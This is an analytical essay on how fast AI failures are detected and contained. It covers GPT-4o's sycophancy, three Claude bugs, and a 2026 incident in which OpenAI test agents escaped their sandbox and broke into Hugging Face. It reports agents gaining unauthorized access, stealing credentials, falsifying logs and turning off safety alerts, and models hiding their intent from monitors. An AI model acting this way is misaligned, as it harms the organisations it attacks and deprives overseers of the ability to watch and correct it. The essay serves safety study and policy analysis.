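In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made it clear that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the model's standing instructions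 to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI therefore took about three days to recognize the failure and five to contain it fully. That is quick, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so a fault lasting a few days could reach many of them. Users helped catch the failure. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) notes that the rollback followed their widespread reports.

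A weak signal had appeared before the launch, when some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. The automated tests generally looked good, and a trial with a small group of users suggested that people liked the update. OpenAI launched it on the basis of these results, a decision it later called wrong.

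The trial was a poor test for flattery, because people often like being flattered. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and believes this probably made the flattery worse. Training and trial both relied on users' approval, so the trial was likely to miss a fault that training on the ratings had reinforced. This resembles the common-cause failures in the nuclear warning system.

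Sycophancy was a known hazard that OpenAI staff had discussed for some time, but no test before launch measured it. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model flatter users, an effect nobody had foreseen.

### Three bugs at once

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took much longer to recognize a set of faults that summer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) dates the first to 5 August, when some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer texts. The error affected about 0.8 percent of the model's requests. Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their complaints from normal variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late August.

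By then there were two more bugs. One, introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other could exclude the most probable next word from a model's options. The postmortem gives its release date as 25 August in one place and 26 August in another. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the original bug, which sent some requests to the wrong kind of server, far worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

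A hypothetical example shows why the first bug was so hard to detect. Suppose 1 percent of normal answers draw a complaint and 10 percent of answers from the wrong servers do. If 0.8 percent of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall complaint rate rises from 1 percent to only about 1.07 percent, which is easy to mistake for noise. If 16 percent do, it rises to 2.44 percent.

Anthropic gives several other reasons for the delay. Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause.

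The word-selection bug had been present for longer than anyone knew. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a related fault, and it also hid this deeper error. They removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the fault's underlying cause. Until then, monitoring Claude's answers could not have revealed the deeper error.

Anthropic rolled back the change behind the stray characters on 2 September, after eight days. It released the fix for the first bug on 4 September, 30 days after the bug began, and the fix reached the last platform on 18 September. It reversed the word-selection change on 4 September for one model and on 12 September for another. Anthropic announced on 12 September in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that staff had identified the root causes.

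### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

A wrong or flattering answer can do harm, but the harm does not usually spread. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They should have had no internet access or contact with one another.

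The best independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. Their investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July and left out how OpenAI had handled the incident, so the dates of the earlier warnings come from OpenAI's own technical report, published on 26 August.

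OpenAI's staff had at least three chances to see the problem coming:

- *Around 26 May*: an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access.
- *27 June*: a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
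- *5 July*: responders investigated an outage of a shared software service and found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and closed the flaw.

OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again by a different route early the next day, less than 48 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

These failures were detected fairly quickly. The alert of 27 June came about a day after agents first gained administrator access. Most of the delay came from working out what the failures meant, as it did with the foam strikes on the space shuttle. In July the responders found and repaired the flaw, which closed one route, but the agents still had a reason to look for another. The leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

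Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some signals could have triggered an earlier response, but it does not report how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. This makes it hard to judge how unreasonable the 27 June decision was when staff made it.

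A statistical clue was also available. In OpenAI's internal tests, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the people who created the dataset had said that some might be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

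(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

An impossible task was a precursor in Schulman's sense, a condition that makes a dangerous error more likely. OpenAI seems to have recognized this only after the attack.

The delay also did a kind of harm that a leaking valve or a cracked seal does not, because a failure that goes undetected during training can become part of what the model learns. The model mainly responsible for the attack had been in training while the message board and the unauthorized internet access existed. When an agent succeeded by an improper shortcut, training could reward it and make similar behavior more likely. OpenAI's later review found that one of the model's training runs had produced more and more attempts to probe the surrounding systems.

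### How the two companies discovered the attack

The agents first obtained internal information from Hugging Face's systems at 4:38 a.m. UTC on Saturday 11 July. They were running their own commands there by the afternoon, and in under 13 hours they went from controlling a single process to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT firm noze of Hugging Face's later report, puts the last recorded action at 2:14 p.m. UTC on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access. Hugging Face thus contained the attack about 58 hours after the agents reached its systems.

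Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted monitoring with connecting several signals that might each have passed for everyday noise. According to noze, however, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but the alerts did not get a high enough priority for anyone to connect them in time. The weekend may have slowed the response. Hugging Face later said it had improved its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on "any day of the week".

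The company then had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyze. Safeguards on commercial AI models blocked its requests for help because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Staff switched to a model running on their own machines and finished in hours what they said would usually take days.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected. On 19 July at 12:03 p.m. UTC, an OpenAI security tool raised an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems. Responders began stopping the test runs at 5:37 p.m., five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

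On 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face replied it had already done so because someone had used them in the attack. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role the following day.

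The alert of 19 July concerned activity that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might never have discovered the attack through its monitoring. Hugging Face might still have traced the attack to OpenAI, because its own investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server.

The harm was limited. According to a summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the test. The agents also took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Agents with the same access and a more destructive aim could probably have done much more damage in 58 hours, so the limited harm is weak evidence that containment was fast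 enough.

### Later disclosures in 2026

Other break-ins took longer to reach the public. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, three to four months after the earliest test, so they took at most that long to detect.

In September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September and reported that OpenAI stopped the run. OpenAI had disclosed the incident by 25 September, so someone recognized it within five days. That is faster than in July, but one incident cannot show that detection has generally improved.

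### Comparing the delays

The table compares the failures of 2025 with the attack on Hugging Face. The attack appears twice because the victim and the developer recognized it at different times.

| Failure and start | First sign | Time to recognition | Time to containment | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery, 24 April 2025 | Testers' unease before launch | 3 days | 5 days | Users and OpenAI staff |
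| Claude requests sent to wrong servers, 5 August 2025 | Complaints in early August | About 3 weeks or more | 30 days; 44 on all platforms | Users, then Anthropic |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers, 25 August 2025 | Not stated | At most 8 days | 8 days | Users and Anthropic |
| Claude word-selection bug, 25 or 26 August 2025 | Not stated | At most 10 days for the first model | Up to 18 days | Anthropic, then users |
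| Attack as seen by Hugging Face, 11 July 2026 | Security alerts during the attack | At most 58 hours | 58 hours | Its own monitoring |
| Attack as seen by OpenAI, 11 July 2026 | Message board and internet access, about 26 May | 9 days | 8 days to begin stopping tests; 18 to shut down the last version of the model | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |

OpenAI began stopping the tests a day before it learned that its own agents were behind the attack, because it was responding to the other alert. Its containment time is therefore shorter than its recognition time, which shows that staff can act on a failure before they understand it. Stopping the tests put the system in a safe state, much as aborting a landing does on an aircraft carrier.

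People outside the developer helped to expose every failure in the table. Millions of ChatGPT and Claude users could notice that something had changed, but a model used only for internal research has no outside users. The model mainly responsible for the July attack was available to only a few OpenAI staff, and the outsiders who noticed its behavior were the attack's victims. Developers may therefore need better monitoring for internal models than for public ones to detect failures as quickly.

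### What disclosed incidents leave out

The table cannot show how long AI failures usually last, because it includes only failures that someone recognized and made public. Companies may be more willing to publish a failure they handled fairly well. METR acknowledges a related pressure on outside investigators. Its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting them back, and this affected some judgments in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions.

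Slow detections are also missing for a simpler reason, which is that some have not happened yet. Suppose that a failure starts every three days for 180 days, giving 60 in all. Staff discover half of them after seven days and the other half after 120. At the end of the period, they know about 29 of the 30 quick cases but only the ten slow cases that began in the first 60 days. The average delay among the known failures is

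(29 × 7 + 10 × 120) / 39 ≈ 36 days,

although the true average is about 64. The most recent incidents will look as if someone caught them quickly, since those that began recently and take months to find are not yet in the count.

The sample might also make developers look worse than they are. If staff stop a strange test run within minutes, they may not think it worth announcing. A fair estimate would need a record of every alert, including those that staff judged harmless, and the developers have not published one.

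### Monitoring, pauses and restarts

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would block launches over personality and behavior problems, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the measurements looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. Anthropic built tests that better distinguished working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality checks continuously on the systems its customers use.

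OpenAI made larger changes after the Hugging Face attack. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) confirms that the agents had been running without some of the protections the company uses in its products, so that it could measure what the models could do. OpenAI is now extending automatic monitoring of its models' chains of thought, the written reasoning they produce as they work, and aims to cover every model connected to software tools.

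Under the new procedure, the monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of flagging suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that nothing is wrong. This rule reverses the burden of proof that engineers faced during Columbia's last flight. It would also have changed the decision of 27 June, unless the on-call staff could have proved that the agents were harmless.

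If the procedure works as planned, staff will pause a dangerous run within about an hour of the monitor flagging it. The agents took up to 13 hours to get from their first foothold at Hugging Face to broad administrator access, so a pause within an hour would have been fast enough to prevent most of that escalation if the monitor had flagged the run early. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

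That estimate calls for some caution because OpenAI made it after studying the attack and did not publish the system's false-alarm rate. A monitor that flagged half of all test runs would also have caught this one, but staff would soon want to ignore it. METR did not check the estimate, because OpenAI's remedies were outside its investigation.

Monitoring also depends on accurate records of what the agents did. METR found that agents had worked out how to make their records show a different command from the one they had run, and that about seven percent of the transcripts it examined contained false material, always on a small scale. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its monitors see. Either way, unlike an industrial valve, an agent that expects someone to check its work might try to mislead that person.

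OpenAI also halted some of its work. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all workloads that used the responsible family of models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. Staff found and shut down one more version on 29 July. In August, according to Axios, the company announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for models intended for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned run of this kind remained on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in a post on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside security tests.

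The incident of 20 September happened about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run. The company then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models where software tools were involved, and would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. The incident suggests that the earlier measures had not blocked every way out. Better monitoring may also have caught something that would have gone unnoticed in May.

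### When a company has to report

Lawmakers have begun to set deadlines for reporting AI incidents to governments. The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how a company can meet its duties under the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | What starts the clock |
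|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The company becomes aware that its model was involved |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |
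| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | In the bill passed in 2025, the developer learns of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred |

These rules do not cover every failure described here. California's law applies to "critical safety incidents", which mostly involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this substantially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would have counted only under the deception provision, if at all.

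A report due within days will usually be incomplete. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. OpenAI revised its public account of the attack as it learned more, adding, for example, that agents had used four accounts on other services. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that such corrections are not failures if they are dated, because readers can then see what each company knew and when.

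All three deadlines run from when the developer knows something about the incident, so the time taken to detect it does not count. If the EU's five-day limit had applied to the July attack, it would have run from 20 July, when OpenAI linked the break-in at Hugging Face to its agents, not from 11 July, when they broke in. New York's 2025 bill has the strictest wording on this point, because its deadline could start to run while staff who have the relevant facts are still explaining them away. But a developer that has no such facts because it monitors its models poorly could discover a breach after four months, report it the next day and meet all three deadlines.

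## Whether detection can make up for an incomplete list of AI hazards

The tests that AI developers run before launching a model keep missing failures. If developers can't list every hazard beforehand, they could try to catch failures early, as high-reliability organizations do. Researchers have proposed this since at least 2018.

### Proposals from 2018 to 2026

Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argued that wherever an error could be catastrophic, an AI system and the people running it should together work as a high-reliability organization (HRO). The system should monitor its own behavior, the staff and the surroundings for anomalies, near misses and unexpected side effects. It should combine several different models, in case one contains a serious error, and pass each problem to the person best able to handle it. Dietterich also wanted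 the system to check for overconfidence and complacency among the staff, and to be able to halt operations if it found them.

Dietterich thought that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization can't be highly reliable. Police in South Wales had tried face recognition at public events 15 times. It led them to 234 people wanted for arrest but raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 percent of its alarms were wrong. Dietterich thought officers could cope with this by checking every match. An officer with the same software in a body camera, facing someone who might be armed, would have no time to check. The police figures are the only data in his short note, which otherwise applies the five practices of Weick and colleagues to AI by analogy.

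Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) took up the idea in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* and treated organizational failures as one of four main sources of catastrophe. They recommended a strong safety culture and several layers of defense, arguing mostly from past disasters such as Challenger. They pointed out that engineers understand rockets much better than anyone understands AI, which makes it harder to borrow methods from organizations that knew their technology well. OpenAI promised in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework to keep searching for "currently unknown categories of catastrophic risk", but this commitment to extend the list supports only the weak claim about early detection.

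In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should examine themselves critically after near misses and reward employees who habitually look for faults. They read past disasters as cases where people knew the hazards well but failed to act on them for social, political and economic reasons, and they reject the common view that the disasters came from interactions nobody could have foreseen. If AI accidents turn out the same way, developers need to act on what their staff already know more than they need better detection. Schulman argues much the same, and Perrow's objection about hindsight applies to both.

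Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that developers should monitor a whole deployment, including the people, tools and stored memory around a model. Answers that each look harmless can together lead to a dangerous outcome. Kasneci and Kasneci worry most about failures that weaken the people and procedures that would otherwise catch such failures. Their perspective piece organizes other researchers' findings and doesn't estimate how common these failures are.

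In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) considers how to respond if prevention fails. AI developers' safety policies concentrate on testing models and restricting their use, and do little to prepare companies, cloud providers and governments to respond together. Mengesha tentatively proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would keep a library of scenarios. Each company or agency would file a plan listing the signs that would trigger a response, the actions it would take and the resources it would commit. A company might have to post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act. The proposal draws on precedents from nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure.

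The registry would still depend on foresight, because someone has to think of the scenarios. However, a plan for cutting off a model's network access could work in many situations, including some nobody had listed.

All these proposals rest largely on analogy, so their value depends on how closely AI resembles the settings where early detection has worked. The earlier cases suggest six conditions:

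- A sign of the failure appears before the harm.
- Whatever watches for the sign does not fail along with the system.
- Someone has enough time to act.
- The system has a safe state.
- The technology is stable enough for people to learn from past failures.
- People can survive the early errors from which they learn.

### Signs and the monitors that look for them

AI agents often leave plenty of signs to examine. An agent usually works in many steps, and its developer can record every command it runs and the reasoning it writes. Staff can replay this record as often as they like.

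OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed in new ways when employees tried it out in 2026. Tests before deployment had missed these failures. OpenAI paused access, used records of the failures to build new tests, and began monitoring whole sessions. Staff then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

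Other failures leave no sign in any single output. Kroll and colleagues describe a healthcare model that used the past cost of patients' care to estimate how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. Its developers were worried about bias but didn't see that their choice of measure would cause it. Only someone who compared groups of patients could have seen the pattern, and by then the model could already have been doing harm.

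Developers also have to decide what to monitor. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The attack began in a cybersecurity test where OpenAI was not running its monitors for misbehavior. Early detection doesn't require a list of possible failures, but in this case it depended on OpenAI's judgment of where failures would occur, which was mistaken.

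The monitors may also fail along with the system they watch. Agents working on two of OpenAI's internal coding tasks weakened and turned off alerts meant to flag misbehavior, as ETV Bharat reported in *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026). Even without interference, a monitor built like the model it checks may share its blind spots, which would be a common-cause failure. Dietterich's suggestion of combining different models helps only if they make different errors. Human reviewers may miss failures too, because, as Kasneci and Kasneci warn, people who get many satisfactory results come to trust a system too much, and severe failures may be too rare to correct that trust.

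A model may also behave differently when someone is testing it. Kasneci and Kasneci conclude from other researchers' controlled experiments that a model that complies under one kind of oversight may not comply under another. OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model is harder to catch by monitoring its written reasoning if it leaves out its intention to cheat. If a monitor raises no alarms, the model may be behaving well or the monitor may be unable to detect its misbehavior. The low error counts in Edmondson's hospital units were ambiguous in the same way.

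### Time to act and a safe state

Automated monitors can work much faster than the procedures that failed before the July attack. When a model reached the internet during training in September 2026, OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. By November, OpenAI could stop the output of a research workload within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If both figures are typical, stopping a workload now takes very little time, and almost all the delay comes from noticing the failure and deciding what it means.

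Eighteen minutes is short compared with the hours agents needed in July to gain broad access to Hugging Face's systems. But the time before harm could shrink too as agents become faster or more skilled. An agent that could do serious damage in 10 minutes would finish before an alert that took 15 minutes to arrive.

Developers can gain time by separating an agent's decision from its action. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that a model only propose actions, while separate software decides whether to authorize them. Low-risk actions could go ahead automatically, medium-risk actions would need a person's confirmation, and high-risk actions would need independent verification. This adds slack, much as the distance between aircraft does in air traffic control, but it makes agents slower. Someone must also decide beforehand which actions are risky, and a harmful plan built entirely from low-risk actions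 might still get through.

A developer can usually switch off a model safely if it runs on the developer's own servers. The developer doesn't have to diagnose the problem first, just as a sailor can abort a landing without knowing exactly what is wrong. One repair to the model or its safeguards can then reach every user, whereas an airline that finds a faulty part has to replace it on each aircraft.

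Switching a model off becomes less safe as more people depend on it. A hospital that suddenly lost an AI system it used for urgent diagnoses might harm its patients. Stopping a model also doesn't undo what it has already done. The Chinese technology journalist 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that OpenAI wants developers to be able to identify every later use of a misaligned model (one that doesn't act as its developers intend) so they can remove the effects of its output.

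A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, gives up this safe state. Anyone can copy the weights and run the model on their own computers. The developer can release a corrected version but can't make people use it or recall the copies they already have. Early detection could still give possible victims time to strengthen their defenses, but it would no longer let the developer contain the failure.

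A model could also escape recall by copying its own weights to outside computers. Mengesha gives the example of a model that does this but can't then improve itself, and finds that current safety policies have no explicit response to such a case.

### Learning from early errors

The HROs in the early studies learned over decades from technology that changed slowly, whereas AI developers may replace a model within months. OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after it launched GPT-6 Astra, because the newer model did worse on alignment tests. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in the blogger Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newer model was less honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. A clean record for the older model would have been a poor guide to the newer one's behavior.

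Kroll and colleagues describe a similar problem in aviation. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. The airliner's version had important differences, which nobody explained to the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

Developers can keep the same sandboxes (closed environments for running models), networks, logs and alert procedures from one model to the next. What staff learn about a gap in a network probably still applies to the next model, while lessons about a model's behavior go out of date sooner. This is a reason to put more trust in safeguards that work regardless of the model's goals.

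Developers could also learn faster by sharing their close calls. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misalignment in September 2026, along with six incidents it had not reported before. The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI acknowledged that the industry has no common standard.

This learning doesn't help if the first serious error leaves no chance to recover. OpenAI could learn from the attack on Hugging Face because the damage was limited. Zvi suggests that some interference with other people's systems during training might be acceptable if the damage stayed well within OpenAI's ability to pay and the company did pay. Unbounded damage would be a very different matter. Mengesha argues that as possible harms grow and response times shrink, learning by doing becomes "undesirable or infeasible". Wildavsky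 and Weiner prescribed anticipation for these dangers.

Whether early detection is reliable enough therefore depends on the model, how people use it and the worst harm it could cause. A developer that relies on early detection should have to show that the conditions for reliable detection hold for its own system.

### A safety case based on detection

A safety case is one way to show that detection can make up for an incomplete list of hazards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers often build such an argument by listing the hazards and showing how they have controlled each one. An argument based on detection would instead establish an upper limit on how often unlisted failures lead to harm.

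Let *f* be the number of unforeseen failures that begin in a year, counting only those that would cause harm if nobody stopped them, and let *p* be the share that staff and their safeguards contain. Then

harmful escapes per year = *f* × (1 − *p*).

If 20 such failures occur each year and the developer contains 95 percent of them, one escapes each year. To reduce that to one a century, or 0.01 a year, the developer would have to contain 99.95 percent, since only 0.01 / 20 = 0.0005 of the failures could escape.

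| Unforeseen failures per year | Share contained | Harmful escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | One a year |
| 20 | 99% | One every 5 years |
| 20 | 99.95% | One a century |
| 200 | 99.95% | One a decade |

The last row shows why containment has to improve as AI use grows. If a company runs ten times as many agents and has ten times as many failures, a monitoring system that was good enough before will let through ten times as many escapes.

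Whether one escape a year is tolerable depends on what an escape can do. It might be acceptable for stray characters in a chatbot's answers, but not for an attack on a hospital's computers. A safety case of this kind would need evidence on several points:

- *Consequences*: the developer names the outcomes that must not happen and shows the worst that an escape could do in the setting where the model runs.
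- *Failure rate*: staff estimate *f* from complete logs, including near misses and attempts that a barrier stopped.
- *Containment*: one team plants failures that the monitoring team has never seen, then measures whether the response comes before the harm would.
- *Expiry*: the developer states which changes, such as a new model or a new software tool, would require staff to repeat the tests.

The developer would still need to foresee a good deal about outcomes and surroundings, but would not have to list every cause of failure. This resembles the method Schulman describes.

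The hardest part is showing that *p* is high enough. To be 95 percent confident that its containment rate is at least 95 percent, a developer would need to contain 59 failures in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. At 20 failures a year, this would take about three years. For a rate of 99.95 percent, the developer would need to contain about 6,000 in a row, which would take about 300 years. Staff could plant thousands of test failures much faster, but only of kinds that someone had already thought of.

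Several layers of defense could in principle contain 99.95 percent of failures. Three independent monitors that each miss 5 percent of failures would together miss only about one in 8,000. But monitors, like other backups, can all fail for the same reason. If one failure in 100 evades all three this way, containment can't exceed 99 percent.

### From known failures to unknown ones

A monitor's score on past failures may overstate how well it would do on new ones. OpenAI replayed the recorded actions of the July agents with its new monitors running. According to Business Today, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. This is good evidence that the monitors would catch the same attack again, but weaker evidence that they would catch a new attack the company hasn't studied. OpenAI has published no independent check of the result, and the recorded agents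 couldn't react to the new monitors, as live ones might.

Another problem with the test cases is that a company can replay only the failures it has discovered. Suppose that 100 failures occur. Eighty leave obvious traces, and the monitors have a 95 percent chance of catching each. The other 20 leave faint traces, and the monitors have a 10 percent chance of catching each. On average, the monitors catch 76 of the obvious failures and two of the faint ones, so their true detection rate is 78 percent.

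Now suppose that staff build a test from those 78 discovered failures, and that the monitors have the same chances as before. They should catch

(76 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.10) / 78 ≈ 93 percent.

The test results are much better than the monitors' real performance because the test leaves out most of the failures that are hard to see. If there are 20 failures a year and staff contain every one the monitors catch, the company would expect about 1.4 escapes a year, but the true figure would be 4.4.

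A fairer test would exclude an entire kind of failure when building the monitor. For example, engineers could build a monitor without any examples of agents that hide files, then measure how often it catches such agents. By repeating this for each known kind of failure, they could estimate how much performance drops on a kind the monitor was built without examples of. The estimate would still be too optimistic if the unknown kinds are stranger than the known ones, but it would be better than one based on replaying familiar incidents.

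Developers can also check the activity that their monitors don't flag. OpenAI sends a random sample of the activity that its first filter doesn't flag to a more thorough reviewer, because it is still assessing whether the filter detects unknown forms of misalignment. If the reviewer examined a random tenth of the unflagged activity and found three bad cases, the filter probably missed about 30 in total. This estimate excludes failures that the reviewer also misses.

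AI models can also look for gaps. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, break through security boundaries or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. The models may find routes that no person had listed. But they test the barriers fully only if they really try, and adding more models won't reveal a blind spot they all share.

### OpenAI's proposal for training

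In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case. OpenAI describes that as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings emergent complexity.

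The technical guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main measures:

- *Alignment training*: developers review the training tasks so that models don't earn rewards by cheating. They also track whether models recognize tests, and set thresholds that would block further work. The automatic graders don't see a model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach models to evade the monitors that read it.
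- *Containment*: developers repeatedly attack their own sandboxes and research networks, using versions of the model from the training run. They keep records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
- *Monitoring*: live monitors look for misaligned actions and are set to miss as few as possible. A serious alert notifies someone on call and can pause the run automatically.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, describes further checks by people. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the safety case, independently estimates the risk, and writes up both in a dissent, to which the training team has to respond. Several senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff discover something that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, they start a plan for pausing all affected runs. OpenAI also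 wants developers to investigate the causes of any serious incident and publish what they find.

The proposal combines anticipation with early detection, so it fits the weak claim. Sandboxes and records that cannot be altered would help with a failure whatever its cause. The written dissent is a formal way to ask what the training team has left out. If a run pauses when nobody answers a serious alert, stopping it no longer depends on an overworked engineer's decision.

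According to 卜, OpenAI wants monitors that reliably catch known types of misaligned behavior. That is a sensible minimum, but even a perfect score on known types would not show how often unforeseen failures would be contained.

Zvi welcomes the proposal and thinks full implementation would put developers "miles ahead" of where they are. He also worries about what he calls "the enumeration pattern", presumably the habit of listing risks one by one and treating the list as complete. He thinks even the whole set of measures would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He doesn't explain this in detail, but the difficulty of proving a very high containment rate gives his view some support.

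Zvi's most practical suggestion is to count an attempt as an incident as soon as a model makes it, even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. High-reliability theorists treat near misses the same way, and the escape-rate calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model makes 20 harmful attempts in a year and a sandbox blocks all but one. A developer that counts only the successful attempt will record one failure and may not realize that a weaker sandbox would have let many more through.

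*OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, makes another criticism, that OpenAI restored access to its long-task model after a pause without a formal standard for doing so. Safety policies commonly allow work to resume once the developer has reduced the risk to an "acceptable" level, without defining that level. The post cites a scheme by Alaga and Schuett that sets a higher bar for resuming than for pausing, but the scheme doesn't define adequate safeguards for each capability either. Automatic pauses will make the question of when to resume come up more often. Developers could set a limit on harmful escapes and require evidence that the repaired system stays below it.

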